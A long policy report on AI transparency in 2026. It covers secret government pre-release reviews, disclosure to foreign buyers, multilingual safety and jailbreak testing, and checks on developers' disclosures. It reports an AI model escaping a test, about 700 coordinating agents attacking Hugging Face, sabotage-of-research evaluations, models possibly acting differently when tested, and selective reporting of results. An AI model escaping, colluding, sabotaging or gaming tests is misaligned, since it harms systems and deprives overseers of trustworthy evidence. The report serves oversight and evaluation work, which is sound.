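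Customers had no published criteria for when the government might switch off a model, so they couldn't judge whether to keep a second supplier ready. They also couldn't look up what Anthropic had to do to get the models back. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The framework didn't exist yet, so it didn't cause the shutdown. Some of the cost would have come with any shutdown, however clear the rules, and 90 minutes may even have been reasonable if the models were dangerous enough.

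Two weeks after the shutdown, OpenAI was ready to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone, but at the government's request it began on 26 June with a small group of partners. The administration approved customers case by case, and reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to have time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the models (TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*). It was unclear what a customer had to do to qualify. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

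OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and said it should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users who need them, including cyber defenders. A hospital's security team outside the chosen group had to wait, just as attackers did. The delay was short, but nobody outside the government knew at the start how long it would last or what would end it.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such a scheme is voluntary in name only. OpenAI called its own participation voluntary. Both can be right. Nobody is known to have ordered OpenAI to wait, but the company had just seen what happened to a competitor. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a person familiar with the discussions said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good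 graces". This doesn't prove that the government threatened anyone, but a company that doesn't know the consequences of refusing has good reason to agree.

### Why keep the tests secret

Officials have good reasons to hide the test tasks. Developers want high scores on ordinary benchmarks but low scores on a test that can delay a release. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to fail them while leaving its general hacking ability almost intact, and the government would clear a dangerous model. Published tasks and solutions can also end up in the training data by accident, and a high score would then be poor evidence of what the model can do on new tasks. The NSA's tasks might also reveal which weaknesses the agency knows about and how it attacks them.

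Detailed results can help attackers too. Suppose a published test result shows that a model is bad at breaking into cloud services but very good at attacking the controllers in power stations. A criminal group would learn which model to steal or trick, and what to use it for. Defenders would also benefit, but they can take years to replace industrial equipment, and an attacker needs only one vulnerable plant.

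Confidentiality also makes companies more willing to cooperate. The government can't compel them to take part under this framework, and reviewers may ask about a model's design, its training data and the results of internal attempts to break its safeguards. A company that expected its answers to be published would share less or stay out. The government says its list of trusted partners comes from companies' confidential customer lists. Publishing the names could also show thieves where to look for an unreleased model.

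These arguments justify hiding test tasks, detailed results, company documents and perhaps the partners' names. They are much weaker reasons to hide the rules themselves. Publishing how long a review may last would not help a developer train a model to pass the tests, and explaining how to appeal would not reveal a company's trade secrets.

Secrecy also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service notes that collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. The government therefore has to protect this material, whether or not it publishes anything else.

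### What secrecy prevents

Tests contain mistakes, and outsiders such as Epoch AI often find them, but only if the tests' makers release enough information. People outside the government don't have that information about the NSA's benchmark. If its testers set the token budget too low, they might clear a model that would have succeeded with more tokens. Nobody outside could tell whether the model lacked the ability or ran out of tokens.

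Outsiders also can't tell what the tests leave out. Protect Democracy uses the July attack on Hugging Face as an example. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the incident. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, published their own analysis, which found that about 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and that some 700 of them took part in the attack. Other developers could check their own systems for this problem, but they couldn't find out whether the government's review tested for it. They therefore couldn't tell whether their own tests would duplicate the government's or fill a gap.

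Large companies gain an advantage because they have seen the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers largely missed the preview. A small company that trains a strong model can't plan for a 30-day review if it doesn't know whether it will face one. Larger security firms may already be using a model while a small competitor doesn't know how to become a trusted partner. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework.

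But the large companies also bear most of the burden. Many firms with less advanced models will probably fall outside the framework, so they won't have to delay a release or bar their own staff from using a model. The unfairness is mainly in who knows the rules and who gets early access. Publishing the framework and the criteria for partners would remove much of it.

Unchecked discretion is the most serious problem. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives only one political party early access to the best models before an election, or delays a model so that a competitor in which the president's family has invested can release first. These cases are hypothetical, and the think tank is strongly critical of Trump. But secrecy also makes an honest decision hard to defend. The Department of Defense had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, before Commerce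 acted against the company's models. The think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. Without published criteria, the public can't tell whether the government was responding to a danger or retaliating against Anthropic.

Congress also had no public terms for GOLD EAGLE when it had to consider in the autumn whether to extend the legal protections for companies that share cyber threat information. The programme depends on those protections, and Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) points out that a senior official had said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without an extension.

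### Publishing the rules but not the technical findings

De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release. She asks whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about how the review works. Her questions help separate what the government could publish from what it needs to classify.

| De Mooy's question | What the public knows | What the government could publish | What it could keep secret |
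|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Leaked wording with undefined terms | A screen based on computing power or ability, and the kinds of ability that matter | Test tasks and detailed scores |
| How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out? | Up to 30 days, with no stated rule for the start, extensions or expiry | The start, the maximum length and what happens at the end | Start dates for models that nobody has announced |
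| Who gets early access? | About 100 organisations had access in August, under unpublished criteria | The criteria and how to apply | Names, where they would expose customers or help thieves |
| How can a developer challenge a decision? | No published procedure | The procedure and the authority that hears appeals | Technical evidence, which the developer would see with limited redactions |
| What will the public be told, and when? | No duty to publish anything | Yearly numbers of reviews, with durations and outcomes, and prompt notice of any restriction | The technical reasons for a restriction |

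Export controls show that a government can publish its criteria while keeping its testing methods secret. For decades, the US government has published limits on properties such as encryption key length and processor speed, but classified its methods for assessing them. Exporters can find out which rules apply to them without seeing classified information. The EU also publishes its criteria for classifying AI systems, according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, which compares them with the American benchmark.

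But the comparison fails in one important respect, because a manufacturer chooses its product's key length, while a developer finds out how good its model is at hacking only by testing it. Even if the government published an exact capability threshold, a developer couldn't be sure which side of it a classified test would put its model on. De Mooy proposes using the public figure only as a screen. For example, every model above a certain amount of computing power would go to the government for review, and officials would then use the classified tests to determine whether it was dangerous. A screen will catch some harmless models, but they would only be reviewed, not banned. Officials would also need to update the screen and look out for capable models below it, because computing power is such a rough guide to ability.

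Publishing durations and outcomes is safer still. If officials reported that they had reviewed nine models in a year, taken three weeks on average and restricted one, attackers would learn almost nothing. With so few companies, readers might guess which model the government had restricted, but customers would notice a restriction on a public model anyway. If the model were unreleased and the news would encourage theft, officials could delay reporting the restriction, though companies sometimes announce unreleased models themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

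The government could also publish how extensively it tested each model. If a model failed all 60 attempts at a secret set of tasks, the upper bound on its success rate would be about 5 percent, under the same assumptions as before. Publishing the number of attempts wouldn't reveal the tasks. But officials couldn't publish such numbers only for models that failed, because silence about the next model would suggest that it had succeeded. They would have to publish the same types of information for every model, perhaps with broad ranges instead of exact scores. Britain's AI Security Institute already publishes some results of its cyber tests, including those on Mythos Preview, so a government can inform the public while keeping some of its testing confidential.

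De Mooy also wants developers to be free to release a model when the review period ends, unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why. This would stop a review from becoming an indefinite ban, but an understaffed agency could run out of time and a dangerous model could be released untested. Officials could reduce that risk by starting the review period only when they have working access to the model and everything else they need to test it. They would still need a legal power to stop a release in an emergency, and a voluntary framework doesn't give them one.

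These rules would have changed the two cases of June 2026 differently. GPT-5.6 might not have reached the public any sooner, since its 12-day limited preview was well within 30 days, but customers would have known the latest release date and how to apply for early access. Anthropic might still have had to withdraw its models at once, but the government would have had to name its legal authority, give the company its reasons and explain how to get the models back, though it could have kept the technical evidence secret.

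A published framework would still last only as long as the administration was willing to follow it. De Mooy suggests requiring officials to notify an inspector general or Congress if they stop reporting, and having the process eventually expire unless Congress renews it. Congress would probably have to write such duties into law, because a president can revoke an executive order at any time, and CAISI's reports stopped without any public decision that outsiders could challenge.

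## How to inform users and governments in other countries

When Anthropic had to switch off two models in June 2026, customers abroad lost access because of a decision their own governments had no part in. Any country, company or person that relies on a foreign model runs this kind of risk, because the developer answers mainly to its own government. The European Union can fine foreign developers because few would give up its market, but a small country that made the same demands might lose the model. A country that buys no AI can still be attacked with it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in November that countries are not equally able to address the dangers and that those exposed should have a voice, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026).

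Suppose the health ministry of an East African country wants to give rural clinics an assistant based on an American model. Nurses will write to it in Kiswahili about local diseases and the medicines they have in stock. The developer's system card reports the results of English-language tests of how well the model writes software and whether it could help to make a weapon. The ministry also needs to know how often the model makes up an answer, whether its safeguards work in Kiswahili, which uses the developer advises against and where patients' data goes. It needs to know how much notice the developer will give before changing or withdrawing the model, and whom to call if something goes wrong.

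The developer can answer most of these questions easily, but it may know less than the ministry about whether the model gives good medical advice in Kiswahili, because the ministry has nurses who can judge the answers. For that question, the ministry mainly needs access to the exact version it would buy, before it signs a contract, and permission to publish what it finds.

### What users say they are missing

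*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 400 people conducted between October 2025 and April 2026. Of the respondents, 250 were ordinary users of generative AI, 94 built AI systems or products that use them, and 56 worked on AI policy. They rated the importance of 13 transparency features, such as cited sources, privacy information and independent audits, and said whether an AI tool they used offered each one. The researchers calculated a gap for each feature by converting its importance rating to a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracting the percentage of people who said it was available. A feature that everyone considered essential and nobody had would have a gap of 100 points.

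The average gap was 35 points for users, 22 for policymakers and 17 for builders. All three groups wanted similar things, above all accurate answers and data protection. But only 28 percent of users said current practices met their needs very well, compared with 53 percent of builders and 49 percent of policymakers. One of the largest gaps was for indicators of how confident the system is in an answer, at 55 points for users and about 30 for each of the other groups.

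Only 29 percent of users had heard of or used system cards, compared with 73 percent of builders. Users also want different information for different tasks. For a low-stakes question, 12 percent ranked a statement of the system's proper uses and limits among the three most useful features, compared with 44 percent for a health question.

The gaps are rough measures. They combine a rating with a yes-or-no answer, and they record what people believe is available, so builders may have smaller gaps partly because they know where to look. The researchers also left out people who didn't know whether a feature existed, and 121 of the 400 couldn't say whether independent audits existed. The survey is weakest on people like the nurses, because every participant had to speak English and only 12 lived in countries below the World Bank's upper-middle-income group. Their average gap was slightly larger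 than the one in rich countries, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance.

Few people read system cards, but Smith and colleagues don't accept this as a reason for developers to publish less. They ask for the same information in forms that more people can use. For the clinics, this could be a page in Kiswahili on what the assistant is for, when to distrust it and what happens to patients' details. The ministry's specialists would still need the full system card to write that page.

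### Why a user benefits from comparable figures

A published guessing rate would partly meet the demand for confidence indicators. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, asks models factual questions. Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the firm measures how often it guessed instead of declining to answer, and calls this share the "hallucination rate". *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

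A buyer also needs to know how often each model is right. If a model answers a share $a$ of $N$ questions correctly and guesses on a share $g$ of the rest, the number of wrong answers is

$$N(1-a)g.$$

Suppose the ministry asks two models 1,000 medical questions. The first answers 700 correctly and guesses on 59 percent of the other 300, giving 177 wrong answers. The second answers only 500 correctly but guesses on 4 percent of the rest, giving 20 wrong answers. The first model gives 200 more right answers and 157 more wrong ones, so the second is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A wrong answer very likely does that much harm when a nurse asks about a dose and can't check it. A medical student with a textbook might prefer the first model.

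The ministry can make this comparison only if somebody asks every model the same questions and counts guesses the same way. If each developer chose its own questions and definition, the ministry couldn't tell whether 4 percent was better than 11. Even Artificial Analysis's figures aren't fully comparable, because it ran GPT-6.2 Astra and Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. The rates may also differ for medical questions in Kiswahili, so the ministry should use these figures to choose which models to test, and then measure the rate on its own questions.

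### Tests across languages

Government institutes have tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. The participants tested two models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Human reviewers judged whether the answers were acceptable.

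Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, though every language's average stayed within about 10 to 15 percent of the English average. But in the jailbreaking tests, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Both models protected privacy better in some other languages than in English.

The institutes also had a third model grade the answers and compared its grades with the human reviewers'. The model and the reviewers disagreed in more than 5 percent of cases in six of the ten languages, including 19 percent in Japanese and 15 percent in Telugu. The most common disagreement was over answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful information, which the model accepted. A developer that relies on such a grader could therefore report that its safeguards work in Telugu when a Telugu speaker would find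 that they don't.

Translating a test doesn't always make it suitable for another country. The Canadian reviewers found that one prompt, meant to test whether the models would violate copyright, concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. A model that helped with the request would have failed the test for doing something legal in Canada.

The most important result for the health ministry is that the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in Kiswahili. But Vij and colleagues call them only Model A and Model B, so the ministry can't tell which one to choose. The institutes had reason to be cautious, because they mainly wanted to improve testing methods, based the results on a single run in each language and had few reviewers. Still, anyone can download both models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, so the institutes didn't need to promise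 anonymity to get access. They could name the models in future exercises once they have enough runs and reviewers to trust the differences.

Both models also date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about what the clinics would use now. The same network has since held a third exercise, on models that act as agents, which the UK AI Security Institute describes as another step towards better testing practice. For now, a country gains more from reusing the exercises' methods and translated prompts, which the institutes have made public, than from relying on the scores.

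### What the international channels provide

No international body can make a developer disclose anything to a foreign health ministry. Governments and companies have instead set up several voluntary channels.

| Channel | What it makes available | To whom | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | An assessment of the scientific evidence | Everyone | It places no duties on developers |
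| Joint tests by national institutes | Methods, prompts and anonymised results | Everyone | Voluntary |
| OECD reporting framework | Companies' answers to a common questionnaire | Everyone | Voluntary |
| New Delhi commitments | Summaries of how people use AI, and tests in more languages | Mainly policymakers and researchers | Voluntary |
| Paris Call | Capabilities, limits and known risks, test findings in a standard format, and incident alerts | The public for non-sensitive findings, governments and companies for alerts | A political promise without deadlines or penalties |

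The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the easiest to use for a government without its own specialists. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated someone to its advisory panel, but the independent experts who wrote it had full control of the content. It makes no specific policy recommendations. The experts depend on evidence that others provide. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, they found that developers often keep key information to themselves and that tests before release don't always predict how a model behaves in use. Such a report also becomes outdated quickly, and by December 2026 this one was ten months old.

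The OECD's framework grew out of a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed in 2023 in its Hiroshima process. Since 2025, companies have been able to answer a questionnaire on how they follow the code, including how they assess risks, secure their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. About twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The common questions make it easier to compare companies' policies, but each company describes its practices in its own words. The health ministry could learn from the answers that a developer tests its models in several languages, but it would have to look elsewhere for a particular model's score in Kiswahili.

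The commitments from the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 come closer to what the ministry needs. Companies promised to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their systems, according to Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). They also promised to strengthen evaluations across languages and cultures. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Indian developers such as Sarvam AI, according to The Asia Group's *India’s AI Trajectory*. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the language commitment clear but nonbinding. It will help the ministry only if companies publish results for each language, because an average over thirty languages could look good even if the model did badly in Kiswahili. Usage data can help a government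 plan for changes in jobs, but they are poor evidence of what a model could do for an attacker.

In the Paris Call of 9 November, as it appears in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), frontier developers commit to "disclose model capabilities, limitations, and known risks". The signatories also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which could hold test tools and results. If they do, a ministry could compare models in one place.

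The declaration doesn't specify how soon a developer must disclose, in how much detail or to whom. "Known risks" doesn't clearly include questions a developer has identified but left open. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories commit in general to sharing information and giving early warning about incidents, but they only "recognize the value" of aligning their definitions and sharing timely information about serious cases. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, points out that it contains no shared risk limits.

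The list of signatories is still changing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, and invites others to join. The Dutch version, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI without explanation. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI appear on both lists. China, Google and Meta did not sign. Neither did the United States, although its Treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

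Google and Meta had both accepted the New Delhi commitments, which cover less sensitive information, but they did not join the Paris promise. They can still publish information without it, as Google DeepMind does when it reports its own test results. But if either company changes what it publishes, its customers can't appeal to the Paris promise.

A buyer can make some of these promises binding by putting them in a contract. The health ministry could require its supplier to provide test results in Kiswahili, 90 days' notice before withdrawing a model unless a government orders otherwise, and a warning within a day of any incident that affects the clinics. A small country has little bargaining power on its own, but several that share a language could negotiate together. A contract protects only the customer, so a neighbouring country would have no rights under it if somebody used the same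 model to attack its power grid.

### What China discloses

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download the weights of many of their models. The ministry could test such a model in Kiswahili, keep the version it had tested and run it on its own computers, so that no foreign government could switch it off. The ministry would still have to find out for itself much of what the model can do, because the weights don't include the results of the developer's own tests.

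Some of those tests are public. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, which *Nature* published in September 2025, includes a safety evaluation in 50 languages. The company rated the model's own safety as moderate, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o. It rated R1 as safer when combined with the risk controls on DeepSeek's service. A clinic that ran the downloaded model would need to add its own controls. The evaluation mostly measures whether the model gives harmful answers, which is easier to test than how much the model could help a skilled attacker.

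The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute, has examined such dangers more directly. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested Chinese and American models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and self-replication, and concluded that none had crossed its "red lines". Both documents describe models from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the Chinese models of late 2026.

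Chinese authorities receive information that the public doesn't. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), companies whose services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. Officials can also ask about the training data and how the algorithm works. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), a technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, requires companies to test with a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and content that violates "core socialist values". At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must pass.

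The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes lists of registered services but not their test results. A foreign buyer who sees that a service is registered therefore learns something about its content controls but almost nothing about its ability to break into computers. The 2023 measures also apply only to models offered to the public in mainland China, so they exclude models that a company uses only internally and seem to exclude those it offers only abroad.

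### Whether rival states should share what they know

The United States and China each have reasons to fear what the other's unreleased models can do. If neither discloses anything, officials on both sides may assume the worst and press their own developers to shorten testing. A lack of information could also turn an accident into a crisis. An American company's model could escape from a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, and damage a power company's systems in China. Chinese officials might think the damage was a deliberate attack unless somebody quickly told them it was an accident.

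Rivals have dealt with a similar danger before. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, and to give the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. The notices made both sides less likely to mistake a test for an attack, and they didn't reveal how to build a missile.

Sharing information about AI with other countries could help rival states. A high score could spur on a rival state, as it could a rival company, while a low one may reveal where a country's defences are weak. Test methods can also help a rival. For example, the encouragement that led Claude Mythos Preview to its attack on shortened AES would be useful to someone trying to get more out of a Chinese model. A government that exaggerated or hid its own results could learn from an honest partner and give nothing reliable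 in return. Guterres made a related point about pauses in September, warning that voluntary pauses that were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" would not solve the problem (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

These objections are strong for attack methods and detailed results on unreleased models, but weak for public system cards, which Chinese officials can already read, and for warnings about escaped models. A government that receives such a warning can check part of it by searching its own networks for the model. The sender reveals little, because the victim would probably have found traces of the intrusion anyway. Rival governments could therefore begin with a hotline for incidents and an exchange of safeguards that don't make a model more capable, and wait to share unreleased models' test scores until they have some way to check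 them.

### The UN's call for a framework within a year

On 23 November, at the end of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres urged UN members to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. He asked for credible ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)).

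The next day he told the Security Council that a new scientific panel gives all countries "the same evidence to work from" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Shared evidence would help a health ministry that can't afford its own experts, but if developers keep their most important results secret, the panel faces the same limit as the *International AI Safety Report*. The summit's participants also proposed regional pools of the processors that run AI models. With access to one, the ministry could test downloadable models in Kiswahili itself, though it would still need the developer's cooperation to test a closed model.

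Guterres's call for talks creates no duties, and he leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will have to persuade governments to act on it. A common testing regime within a year looks unlikely while the United States and China stay out of even the nonbinding Paris Call. An agreement to report escaped models and other serious incidents would be easier to reach, because both countries would want such warnings.

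## How to check that disclosures are accurate and complete

Most of what developers disclose about their models comes from tests that nobody else has run. A disclosure is accurate if its statements are true, and complete if it leaves out nothing that would change a reader's decision. Careful readers can often spot a gap, but they need access to the model or the company's records to check whether a number is right.

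### How true statements can mislead

A developer can choose which results to report. Suppose the fictional Larkspur 2 really takes over one simulated network in twenty. A batch of 20 attempts then has a 36 percent chance of containing no successes. If the developer runs five batches, the chance that at least one of them contains no successes is

$$1-(1-0.36)^5 \approx 0.89.$$

The developer could therefore nearly always publish a truthful "0 out of 20", and no reader could tell from the document that anything had been omitted. An evaluator with the complete log of test runs could detect the omission, as could anyone who had received the developer's test plan in advance.

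Weak elicitation can mislead even if the developer reports every run. Someone else can check for it by repeating the test with better tools and a larger budget. A higher score shows that the first one was too low. An equal score is less informative, because both teams may have missed the same method.

Vague wording is easier to catch, because a reader with a checklist like STREAM can spot claims such as "no meaningful help" without access to the model.

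A document about one model can also be completely accurate while the company uses a more dangerous model internally. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call the resulting mistake "portfolio blindness". They propose comparing all the computing power a company has with the uses it has declared, because a large undeclared training run would use computing power that the declared uses don't explain. The comparison is technically difficult, so they expect evaluators to accept companies' figures without verifying them in all but the deepest audits.

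Correct results can become outdated too. If a developer gives a model a new tool or relaxes a filter after testing, customers can do things with it that the testers couldn't, even though the weights haven't changed. Evaluators can check that the version they tested is the one in use. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to come with the conditions it depends on, and to expire when those conditions change.

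### What each check costs and what it can find

The dollar figures below are rough estimates by Brundage and colleagues for audits of similar depth. The other entries describe the usual case.

| Check | Cost | Independence | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading documents against a checklist | Staff time | High, since it needs no permission | Missing facts, vague promises, changes between versions | Whether the statements are true |
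| Repeating tests on the public model | Usage fees and staff time | High, though the developer controls access to the model | Whether a published score holds for the product customers use | Anything about internal models or versions without safeguards |
| Testing before release | About $300,000 to $600,000 | Lower, since the developer usually sets the access and the dates | Abilities that standard tests bring out, while the developer can still delay the release | Abilities that take long elicitation, or what happened during earlier internal use |
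| Reviewing internal evidence | From about $300,000 to $1 million or more | Lower, since the developer chooses what to share | Whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion | What the company didn't hand over |
| Evaluators inside the company | Up to several million dollars a year | Lowest without legal backing, since evaluators work closely with the staff they assess | Whether staff follow the company's rules, and which models they use | Well-organised deception |

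A company can most easily refuse the checks that need the most access. A government or customer can start with those that need little access and use any gaps they find to decide what to ask for next.

### What the transparency scores measure

Reading documents against a checklist is the only check researchers have applied to a large part of the industry. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of a yearly study from Stanford University, scores each developer out of 100 for what it discloses. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed the least about their training data, the computing power used in training and how people use their models after release.

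Part of the fall in the average score may come from harder criteria. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, says the 2025 edition was the first to change the original list of criteria, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, much more than the average fall of 18 points, which suggests that Meta also disclosed less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that companies selling to other businesses were considerably more transparent than the rest, perhaps because business customers ask for documents before signing a contract.

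The index measures how much companies publish, not whether it is true. IBM's score of 95 is therefore not evidence that IBM tests its models for dangerous abilities more thoroughly than a company that scored 40, but it does mean outsiders have more statements from IBM to check.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the promises companies made in 12 safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of its competitors on every criterion would score 54 percent, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

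Companies could improve most by copying each other in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The median governance score was 20 percent, but a company that combined the best existing practices would have scored 75 percent. For risk analysis, the median was 17 percent and the combined score would have been 39 percent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risks may still be under development.

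Most companies' frameworks scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has yet identified. Many companies also wrote that they "may consider" a major step such as pausing development, or would act "as appropriate". Outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept a promise like that. Some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without a clear justification, which readers can discover only by comparing the versions.

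A low score doesn't prove that a company is careless. Stelling and colleagues checked whether companies had made commitments but did not assess how good those commitments were or whether staff followed them, so a company may do much more than it promises, or less. The scoring also involved judgment, but the researchers published their quotes and reasons for all 780 combinations of company and criterion, so readers can find exactly where they disagree.

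### Testing the model from outside

Testing a public model can take only a couple of days, as peralice's experiment with Fable 5.2 did. But testers need a version without safeguards to estimate the worst case, and only the developer can supply one.

Testers with pre-release access may still see different things at different companies. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company. One was an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. The testers could read the full reasoning that Anthropic's models wrote out as they worked, but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. Without the reasoning, a tester can see that a model did its job properly but has less evidence about whether it did so because it suspected a test.

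Early access is worthwhile because developers can still act on the results. According to Brundage and colleagues, the British institute and its American counterpart have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. To keep the tests useful, Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies promise not to train on the questions and that evaluators add distinctive markers to their test material so they can later detect whether a model has learned it.

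Testing the finished version of a model still comes too late to cover internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so such a test could not have caught it. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to work inside AI companies as an evaluator, but the argument holds for any model that staff use long before its release.

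### METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic has let METR examine the internal evidence behind several of its risk reports. In 2025 the company argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts so that METR could judge whether the missing passages mattered. METR agreed with the company's assessment. In March 2026, METR found the evidence in a similar report on Opus 4.6 generally clear but wanted more analysis in places (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026).

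METR (2026) was much more critical in May. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey about how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was small and that the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, an error that readers of the summary could hardly have noticed.

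METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. So Anthropic was probably right about the risk but had not shown it, and checking only the conclusion would not have revealed the missing evidence.

The review of Anthropic's August 2026 report revealed a difference between what the company told the public and what it told METR. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated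 from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low and found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

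Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a study of the speed-up that METR published on the same day. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR based its estimate of about 1.9 on Anthropic's scores on a benchmark index, which had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

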